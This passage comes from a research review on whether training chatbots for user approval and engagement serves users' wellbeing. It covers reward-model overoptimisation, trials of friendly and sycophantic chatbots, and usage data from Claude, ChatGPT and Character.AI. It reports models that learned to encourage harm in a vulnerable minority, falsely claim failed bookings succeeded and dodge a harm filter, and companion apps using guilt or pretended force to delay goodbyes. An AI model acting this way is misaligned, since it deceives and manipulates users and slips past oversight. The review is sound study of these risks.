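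Later work has confirmed the rise and fall and found it with other methods. The 2024 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods without a separate reward model. The decline remained after correcting for answer length.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of data. If a company has $M$ comparisons between answers and lets the model move by $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

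$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Moving the model further than the data can support risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found a close fit. They also cite studies in which combining several reward models, or scoring uncertain answers pessimistically, reduced the damage.

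In all of these laboratory studies, the labels come from the standard that the researchers want to satisfy. When a company trains on thumbs-ups, its labels record approval. More labels will help it predict approval better, but if people approve of flattery, training on even a perfect prediction of approval will reward flattery.

### Simulated users who approve of harm

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when some users like answers that are bad for them. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies. Other language models simulated the users who gave the ratings.

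At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful answers in certain situations. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging people who wanted to take drugs or steal, and it agreed more with users' political views, however extreme. When a travel booking failed, it often claimed that the booking had gone through, because the user couldn't see the error and tended to react badly when told about one.

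Not everyone would reward a therapist-like chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the researchers also ran versions where only a minority did. Even when this minority was as small as 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give everyone else sensible advice, since this combination gets the most thumbs-ups. The minority's background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed that cue.

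Harm that affects only a few users is hard to find. If 2% of users are vulnerable, 98% of answers in a random sample would look fine even if every vulnerable user got a harmful one. Two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity often showed little change even in models trained with simulated users who all rewarded harm. When only 2% of the simulated users did, the tests showed no difference from the original model. General test questions don't contain the personal details that trigger the behaviour.

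The researchers tried two kinds of remedy:

- They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, but it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so the models looked safer than they were.
- They had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four variants worked reliably. In the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began talking users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

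No real people took part, and the researchers designed the feedback to reward harm, so the 2% is an assumption and the experiment can't show how many real users would give such feedback. It does show that a very small group can be enough, at least for models of this kind. The researchers found similar harmful behaviour in Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters, but in those runs every user rewarded it. Williams and colleagues think paid raters are less likely to be targeted than users, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. That is a reason for caution about using thumbs-ups from users in training, a method OpenAI used for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

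### Does a preference for harmless answers help?

Companies rarely train on raw approval alone. Many use a preference model, a reward model that learns from people's choices between answers and often from explicit standards too. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tested one that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. The test was whether it discouraged "disempowering" answers, such as those that give a verdict on a personal moral question instead of helping the user work out what they value.

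The researchers had a language model write 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and another model labelled them. The researchers then used the preference model to pick the best of $n$ replies. As $n$ rose to 32, the share of disempowering answers did not change substantially. The preference model sometimes chose a disempowering answer when a better one was available.

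The preference model gave little protection, but it didn't push strongly in the wrong direction either, even though users of the real product tend to rate such conversations highly. The labels were noisy, however, and some replies with identical advice got different labels only because one added a phrase like "but you know best". The selection was also fairly mild, so the experiment could have missed problems that appear only under stronger optimisation. Gao and colleagues calculate the KL divergence from the original model as $K = \log n - (n-1)/n$. This gives about 2.5 for best-of-32, whereas their largest best-of-$n$ experiment reached 10.

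### Asking people after they know the outcome

Training on a better signal can reduce the harm. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that people who rate a chatbot immediately have to guess how things will turn out, and the chatbot influences the guess. A shopping assistant can earn a high rating by falsely saying that a television has the feature you need. If you rate the assistant after the television arrives, the lie no longer helps its rating.

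The researchers trained shopping assistants on two kinds of customer rating, one given immediately and one given after the customer learned how the purchase turned out. A language model played the customer and simulated what happened after the purchase. Training on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction, but the value customers got from their purchases fell below zero. Training on the later ratings raised both satisfaction and value.

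A study with 200 real people then compared two of the trained assistants. Value is −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
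| Average value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received similar immediate ratings, but the one trained on later ratings did better on separate tests of truthfulness and sycophancy, even though its training covered only shopping.

A shopping mistake is easy to reveal, though, because the product either has the feature or it doesn't, and the researchers could tell participants within minutes. Somebody who is slowly becoming dependent on a chatbot may never see a clear outcome. Simulated outcomes are also only as accurate as the simulation.

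Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want companies to offer an optional mode trained for long-term wellbeing, using signals like reduced regret and progress towards the user's own goals. They acknowledge a difficulty they call credit assignment. If a user feels better after three months and 200 conversations, it is hard to know which replies to reward. Immediate reactions are plentiful and tied to particular replies, so training tends to drift back to relying on them.

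Measuring outcomes over a longer period is not enough if the company still measures only use. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a recommender for Related Pins. Its ideal target is return visits within a set period, and it is trained on proxies for those visits that can be measured sooner. A return counts as a success even if the user regrets the time they spent, whereas Liang and colleagues asked people to judge the result.

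### What approval data get right

Users notice many real errors, which is a fair argument for using approval data. In the Chai experiment, their complaints seem to have been more informative than their praise. Avoiding replies that people would ask to regenerate improved retention more than choosing replies that kept them talking. Similarly, training a reward model to avoid replies with one or two stars made conversations 9.8% longer, while training it to find four-star replies added only 1.2%, which could be due to chance.

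Meta's data also contain useful signals. Han and colleagues found that hearts generally correlated with helpfulness, and that people who gave more thumbs-downs on their first day were less likely to be active in the second week. Nie and colleagues used failures in real conversations to fix a chatbot that answered Hindi speakers in English, cutting its failure rate on a difficult test from 75% to 1.5%. Over the whole project, refusals of harmless requests in user traffic fell from more than 20% to under 5%. Some of these improvements could matter for safety, for example if a refused question was about someone's health.

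Users can't report errors they don't notice, like a booking that never went through. Approval may also become less informative once a company trains on it. In the shopping study, people's immediate ratings of the assistant trained on later ratings were significantly correlated with the value they got from it. The researchers found no significant correlation for the assistant trained on immediate ratings.

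## Randomised trials of chatbots that measured appeal and wellbeing

In 2025 and 2026, several teams randomly assigned people to different chatbots to test whether more appealing chatbots are also better for their users. They then asked participants how much they liked the chatbot and how they were doing. Some trials lasted minutes and others lasted weeks.

### Liking and wanting over four weeks

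In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot behaved like a friend. They call a chatbot "relationship-seeking" if it jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, reveals more about itself over time and shows interest in the user, and "relationship-avoiding" if it is cold and formal.

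They controlled this behaviour with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a stack of layers before the model picks its next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the replies in a chosen direction. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one warm and one distant, until adding the vector made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made the distant reply more likely. At layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, they then replaced the activations $h$ with

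$$h' = h + \lambda v,$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is the dose. They used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Written instructions to the model would have been simpler, but users can talk a chatbot out of those. In tests where a simulated user asked the chatbot to change its manner, the steered model hardly changed, while models with written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale.

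Higher doses of the vector made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer, so the trial tested friendliness and agreeableness together.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised the topic (either personal and emotional matters or UK policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered a survey a month later. The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones in the main trial.

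| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | +7.40 (95% interval 5.35 to 9.45) |
| How likeable it was (0–100) | +5.44 (3.42 to 7.46) |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | +0.22 (−1.85 to 2.29) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | +6.04 (p < 0.001) |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.83 (3.20 to 8.46) |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) |
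| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The two health scores combine standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing. Their intervals rule out all but very small average effects. People did feel slightly better straight after talking to a relationship-seeking version, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit also shrank over the month.

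The relationship-seeking versions also lost much of their extra appeal. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the formal versions in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen, while ratings of the formal ones had risen. A one-day test would have shown an advantage nearly three times as large as the one that remained after a month.

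Ratings of the chatbot's appeal peaked at a friendliness dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1, where some people may have found its displays of emotion off-putting. Attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship also peaked at 0.5, so a company that picked the most engaging version would also have picked the one people became most attached to. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale. The median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28, and newer models tended to be friendlier.

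The researchers interpret these results using a distinction from addiction research. "Liking" is the pleasure a person gets from something, and "wanting" is the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep wanting a thing that they enjoy less and less. Among product metrics, a thumbs-up mostly records liking, while a return visit is closer to a measure of wanting. Return visits can therefore rise without people enjoying the product more.

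Kirk and colleagues think they saw the two separate. As people's enjoyment of the friendly versions declined, their sadness at the end of each week grew, and it grew slightly faster than with the formal versions (p = 0.045). The researchers also fitted a trend to each person's ratings. For 23.0% of participants, liking fell while wanting rose, a pattern they call a signal of dependency. They express the effect of the friendly versions on this pattern as a number needed to harm:

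$$\frac{1}{\text{risk with friendly versions} - \text{risk with formal versions}} = 23.$$

For every 23 people who got a friendly version instead of a formal one, one more person showed the pattern, a difference of about four percentage points. The difference was larger, one more person for every 11, between emotional conversations with a friendly version and policy conversations with a formal one.

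"Harm" is a strong word for this pattern. The calculation uses only the direction of each trend, so a person whose enjoyment fell by a point or two counts the same as one who grew thoroughly tired of the chatbot. Sadness grew mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose both the chatbot and a paid daily task.

This trial also couldn't directly measure how much participants wanted to use the chatbot, because they weren't free to use it more. The closest measure came at the end, when the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and that they could either finish immediately or spend extra time saying goodbye. 44% said goodbye. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately friendly version, but the average rate did not differ significantly between the friendly and formal versions, because the coldest version also prompted many goodbyes.

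A month of discussing emotional matters with the chatbot left people more reliant on it, and in slightly worse emotional health, than a month of discussing policy did. The difference in emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11). People who discussed emotional matters were no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so Kirk and colleagues suspect that they missed out on a benefit rather than suffered harm. But those two groups were recruited separately, so that comparison isn't randomised.

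### Heavy use and dependence in a trial of ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and let them decide how much longer to talk. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to talk about anything they liked, personal matters or impersonal ones, which made nine groups.

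Average daily use ranged from about one minute for the lightest user to almost 28 for the heaviest. People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the month and socialised less with other people, even after the researchers accounted for starting scores. They also scored higher on emotional dependence, which covers distress at being apart from the chatbot, and on problematic use, which covers compulsive use with bad consequences.

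These results don't show that heavy use caused the problems, because participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may have turned to the chatbot more. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole study, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The researchers randomised the voice, and it changed how much people used the chatbot. Average use was 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice, about 42% more than with text. If minutes of use were very harmful in themselves, the engaging-voice group should have finished the month worse off.

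The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that the voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group. But it compared people who had used the chatbot for the same amount of time. Since the voices changed how long people talked, adjusting for time can undo the benefit of randomisation. For example, someone who talked for six minutes was a typical user in the voice groups but an unusually keen one in the text group. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the experimental conditions.

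Heavier users were more dependent, but the engaging voice, which increased use, had no detectable effect on dependence. The randomised comparison therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the voice was dangerous, which an analyst with only the usage logs and the final survey would probably have drawn. It doesn't prove the voice safe either. The extra use came to less than two minutes a day, and some of it may reflect only that speaking takes longer than reading. Few participants were very dependent on the chatbot, and the average dependence score after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

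### When people prefer the advice that serves them worse

Trials of sycophantic advice provide the clearest examples of appeal and outcome moving in opposite directions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being in a conflict where users of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds, with these results:

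| Rating from 1 to 7 | Effect of the sycophantic chatbot (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Quality of the responses | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
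| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

In the imagined conflicts, sycophancy reduced willingness to repair the relationship by more, 1.34 points in one experiment and 1.04 in the other. When participants wrote messages to the other person, 75% of those who got the non-sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the sycophantic one. A company choosing between these chatbots by quality ratings or users' willingness to return would have chosen the sycophantic one, which made people less willing to make amends.

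Less willingness to apologise isn't always bad. Nobody had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues also compared a chatbot that approved of people's actions with one that disapproved, without a neutral version. They found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The difference between the groups could therefore be partly due to criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than flattery making them less willing.

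Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral chatbot and ran a longer trial. They assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, on topics where bad advice could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

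Participants found the sycophantic chatbot more understanding and more helpful than the neutral one, and said they were more likely to act on its advice. Those who used it were also less satisfied with their real social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, p = 0.022). They spent no less time with other people, and their emotional wellbeing was no different. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. The researchers suspect that this made ordinary conversation seem harder work by comparison, but the explanation is tentative because they didn't randomise how well understood participants felt.

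The drop in satisfaction was small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had listed it in advance as an exploratory measure. Their main measures of harm, such as whether people became less humble about their own views, showed no significant change. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, participants didn't blame the other party more or consider that person's perspective less after one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot than after one with a neutral chatbot. This suggests that part of the effect in the *Science* experiments came from the critical chatbot, although the two teams measured different things.

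People's preference for sycophancy is better established. In another experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% said they would most want to keep talking to the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

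### Replies that delay a goodbye

In the sycophancy trials, people said they wanted to come back. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, instead measured whether a chatbot could stop people from leaving. They first audited six companion apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app's chatbot and then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app.

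Five of the apps sometimes used guilt, neediness, curiosity or pretended force to keep the user talking. These tactics appeared in 37.4% of their replies on average, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59.0% at PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed to improve wellbeing, never used them. The audit doesn't show why the replies were manipulative, and training for engagement is only one possible reason. Chai reported in 2023 that it had selected replies to lengthen conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of the five.

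The researchers then tested these tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 participants talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, then sent it a goodbye message and received one of six replies. They could leave immediately or keep talking for up to ten minutes, and didn't know that they would earn more for staying. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of the replies, imagined that it came from an app they used, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

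| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell you | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab your arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that you are leaving so soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for you and begs you to stay | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

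All five tactics kept people talking for longer but rarely changed their minds about leaving. Among a sample of participants who carried on writing, 75.4% repeated that they wanted to go, and 42.8% seemed to reply out of politeness.

Curiosity best explained why hinting at something more to say was so effective. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra use. Anger was linked to more messages and words but not to more time, as when people told the chatbot off and left. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 but left enjoyment unchanged at about 57. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15.

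The effect on people's intention to leave the app depended on how obvious the manipulation was. The three most aggressive tactics raised that intention substantially, so a company that used them might prolong conversations but later lose customers. The hint, which was the most effective tactic for keeping people talking, made no significant difference, and neither did the complaint about leaving so soon. A team that used retention as a guardrail against manipulation would therefore probably detect the pretended force but not the hint.

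These were small effects in an artificial setting. De Freitas and colleagues told participants when to say goodbye, and the most effective tactic kept them for less than an extra minute and a half. The researchers did not follow up to see whether participants used a chatbot more the next day or felt worse. The experiments do show that people can stay in a conversation longer for reasons unrelated to enjoying it.

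### Trials that found little harm

Other trials are less worrying. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to either a companion chatbot or word games for 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on social health. But with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would often miss an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, twice the effect on social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

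*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a follow-up four weeks after that trial, in which the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. This counts against the idea that companion chatbots are inherently addictive. It also shows why a company can't treat habit as a measure of harm, since few people would worry about someone who does a word puzzle every morning.

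Advice from chatbots seems to influence what people do. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), randomised 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who had a 20-minute discussion with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, 75% later said they had followed its advice. That would be a success by most commercial measures, but the discussions had no significant long-term effect on wellbeing compared with casual conversations.

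There is some evidence of benefit. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier finding that companion chatbots can relieve loneliness, apparently because people feel heard. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of Flourish at US colleges. The app's chatbot checks in with students and recommends short activities based on research into wellbeing. Using the app more could plausibly help students through these activities, just as listening to more health messages could help the Indian mothers SAHELI encouraged to hear them. But a trial of the whole app can't separate the effect of the activities from the effect of chatting.

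### Intentions, behaviour and time

The trials measured appeal in different ways, and what people said they would do is weaker evidence than what they did.

| Trial | Length | What people said | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Friendly versions were more engaging, and people were sadder when conversations ended | No clear average difference in goodbyes |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | Heavier users reported more dependence | Talked for longer with voice than with text |
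| Cheng and colleagues | One session | Would return to the sycophantic chatbot | Apologised less in messages to the other person |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks | Preferred sycophancy, but were less satisfied with their social lives | Reported no change in time with others |
| De Freitas and colleagues | One session | Would abandon an app that used aggressive tactics | Stayed longer after every tactic |

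None of the five trials measured retention the way a company would. In the trials that lasted for weeks, people came back because they had agreed to take part, and in at least two they earned a bonus for returning. The trials therefore can't show how many people would have returned to a sycophantic or friendly chatbot without being paid. The farewell experiments are the best evidence that people's intentions can poorly predict what they do, because most of the people who kept talking were still trying to leave.

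A short test can exaggerate a chatbot's appeal and miss its effects on emotional health, because some effects weaken with time and others appear only after repeated use. The appeal that friendly chatbots had in the first session faded within a month, and a single conversation with one had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later. The reduced willingness to apologise might also fade, since Cheng and colleagues measured it straight after the conversation. But people who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health after a month of conversations, though not after a single one.

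Feelings towards the chatbot also changed differently across the trials. People in the four-week steering trial felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, while those in the three-week sycophancy trial felt more understood. In the sycophancy trial, this was the only measure taken after each conversation that increased. One possible reason for the difference is that everyone in the sycophancy trial discussed personal problems, while half of the people in the steering trial debated policy.

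Comparing two versions of a chatbot can also miss an effect that both versions have. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some used a chatbot that had information about them from a survey or earlier conversations, and others used one that didn't. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful they found it, depended more on repeated conversations than on personalisation. If repeated conversations with any version make people more attached, an A/B test between versions will show little difference, however large the shared effect. Measuring that effect requires a group with no chatbot, which Ibrahim and colleagues included but most A/B tests of chatbots lack.

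All of these trials were also too small to detect rare harms. The steering trial, for example, found an average effect of zero on emotional health, but the chatbots could still have seriously harmed a few participants.

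## What observation of deployed chatbots shows

Chatbot companies hold records of millions of conversations, and researchers can also survey people who already use chatbots. Because these people chose to use chatbots rather than being randomly assigned to, a link between their use and their wellbeing can have several explanations. But the data cover rare events and long periods that trials miss. The results are mixed on whether engagement is a sign of benefit.

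### Conversations that could distort someone's judgement

Sharma and colleagues, who also ran the preference-model test on disempowering answers, mainly studied real use, analysing about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, replaces their own value judgements or leads them to act against their values.

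A transcript seldom shows what a person really values or what they did next. The researchers therefore measured "disempowerment potential", which means that a conversation is of a kind that could have one of these effects. A small model screened out conversations that clearly posed no such risk, such as coding help, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic gives these rates for severe cases:

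| Type of potential | What a severe case looks like | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user routinely leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of conversations about software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion.

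These rates are rough estimates. More than 95% of the system's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but that is a loose test for something this rare. If the system wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce about 750 false alarms in 1.5 million conversations, equal to two-thirds of the roughly 1,140 severe cases of reality distortion. The system also missed some real cases because the screening step discarded about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings.

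A conversation can have the potential to cause harm without causing any. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message to their sister may be happy with the result. The researchers looked separately for signs that a distortion had occurred, such as a user saying they had acted on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They consider these figures a likely lower bound, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not return to the same conversation to say so.

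### Why a thumbs-up can accompany a bad conversation

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three types of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it doesn't arise just because people rate personal conversations more highly than failed attempts to fix code.

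Approval ratings would therefore not help a company find this problem. But the result doesn't prove that users prefer such answers. Nobody showed them a better answer to the same question, and each rating covered a whole conversation, so a user may have liked some other part of it.

The users who leave ratings also don't represent all users. Anthropic points out that users are more likely to rate very good or very bad conversations, and that pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down sends the company the full text. Suppose ordinary and risky conversations each please half of the users who have them. If pleased and displeased users are equally likely to rate an ordinary conversation, 50% of its ratings will be thumbs-ups. If pleased users are twice as likely as displeased ones to rate a risky conversation, perhaps because displeased users don't want to share something so private, the figure will be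 67%, which makes risky conversations look more popular even though users liked both kinds equally.

Changes in who leaves ratings can also create a false trend. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose during the study, especially after May 2025. Claude may have become worse in this respect, but there are other explanations. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, people have fewer failures to complain about, so personal conversations may make up a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate these causes.

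Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgements and showed signs of regret, and above average when users had come to believe something false. This fits the idea that people rate advice more accurately once they know how it turned out, but the definitions guaranteed some of the difference. The classifier counted an action or value judgement as distorted only if the user expressed regret or something close to it. It accepted statements like "you've opened my eyes" as evidence of a distorted belief, and someone who writes that will probably also press thumbs-up. Still, a company can't rely on ratings to find these cases, because a person who is grateful for a delusion won't report it as a fault.

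### Heavy use and emotional use

Time spent could be a better warning sign if the people who use a chatbot most are the ones who become attached to it. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional involvement, such as affection, requests for emotional support and pet names. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people speak with ChatGPT aloud, and compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had been among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day.

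Power users showed more signs of emotional involvement on every measure, and more than twice as many on some. But among about 6,000 power users who mainly spoke English, most triggered a typical classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations or never. Only the top tenth showed signs regularly, and a small number of people showed them in more than half of their conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each classifier, so the top tenth for affection may not be the same people as the top tenth for seeking support.

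Heavy use is therefore a poor way to identify emotional use, since a warning based on time spent would mostly reach people who were using the chatbot for something else. Consistent with this, power users in a survey of 4,076 users were only slightly more likely than the random sample to consider ChatGPT a friend, although people choose whether to answer surveys, as they do with ratings. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) warns that a group this small may not be noticeable in averages for the whole platform.

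The study also contains a good example of *self-selection*, in which people who choose a product differ from those who don't. In an initial set of nearly 400,000 conversations, most of the classifiers found emotional signs 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the accompanying four-week trial, which randomly assigned who got voice, text conversations contained more emotional signs when averaged across messages. The difference on the platform probably came mostly from who chose voice and what they wanted to talk about, rather than from voice making people more emotional. The trial is an imperfect comparison, because the researchers gave many participants topics to discuss, and nearly 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before.

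### The purpose of use on Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to fictional characters, mentors, romantic partners and other invented personalities. A Stanford-led team, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 US adults who used it. (They are not the researchers of the same surnames who studied Netflix.)

People who used the chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing, with a regression coefficient of 0.27 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.35). People who said that they mainly wanted companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users with the same intensity of use, with a coefficient of −0.48 (−0.70 to −0.25). The two factors also interacted. The published coefficients imply that wellbeing rose with intensity by 0.30 among people with other purposes, but by

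$$0.30 - 0.31 = -0.01$$

among people who mainly wanted companionship. In other words, more intensive use went with higher wellbeing for most users, but made no difference for those seeking company. A dashboard that counted use would have treated both groups alike.

The link with intensity may partly reflect the questionnaire, which measured not only time but also how far chatbots had become part of people's routines and whether they felt proud of using them. Cheerful people may give more positive answers to questions like these. In an analysis based on chat histories, the positive link with intensity disappeared, though only 237 people had shared their histories.

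Purpose is also hard to measure. Only 11.8% of people chose companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but 51% described their relationship with the chatbots in terms like "friend" or "partner". Companionship was associated with lower wellbeing whether it was measured by main reason, descriptions or chat histories. Its interaction with intensity of use was clear only for the main reason, so that finding is much less certain.

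People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to say they used the chatbots mainly for companionship. This suggests that unhappiness may lead people to seek companionship from a chatbot, rather than the chatbot making them unhappy, but a single survey can't establish which is the cause.

### A year with an AI companion

A follow-up could show whether use comes before the change in wellbeing. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. They measured how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they disclosed about themselves.

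People who used the chatbots more at the start did not have significantly lower wellbeing a year later, once the researchers accounted for their wellbeing at the start and their later use. The coefficients for this direct link were only −0.03 or −0.04. (These are standardised, so −0.03 means that people one standard deviation higher on use were 0.03 standard deviations lower on wellbeing.)

The researchers did find indirect links. Heavier users at the start tended to be heavier users a year later, and that later use went with lower wellbeing. Multiplying these two associations gives an indirect link of −0.03 for intensity and −0.02 for disclosure and companionship, as judged from people's own descriptions. All three are statistically significant, though with p-values between 0.025 and 0.048.

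A second analysis tested whether chatbots might take the place of human company. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. For intensity, the indirect link is

$$\underbrace{-0.17}_{\text{chatbot use and time with people}} \times \underbrace{0.14}_{\text{time with people and wellbeing}} \approx -0.02.$$

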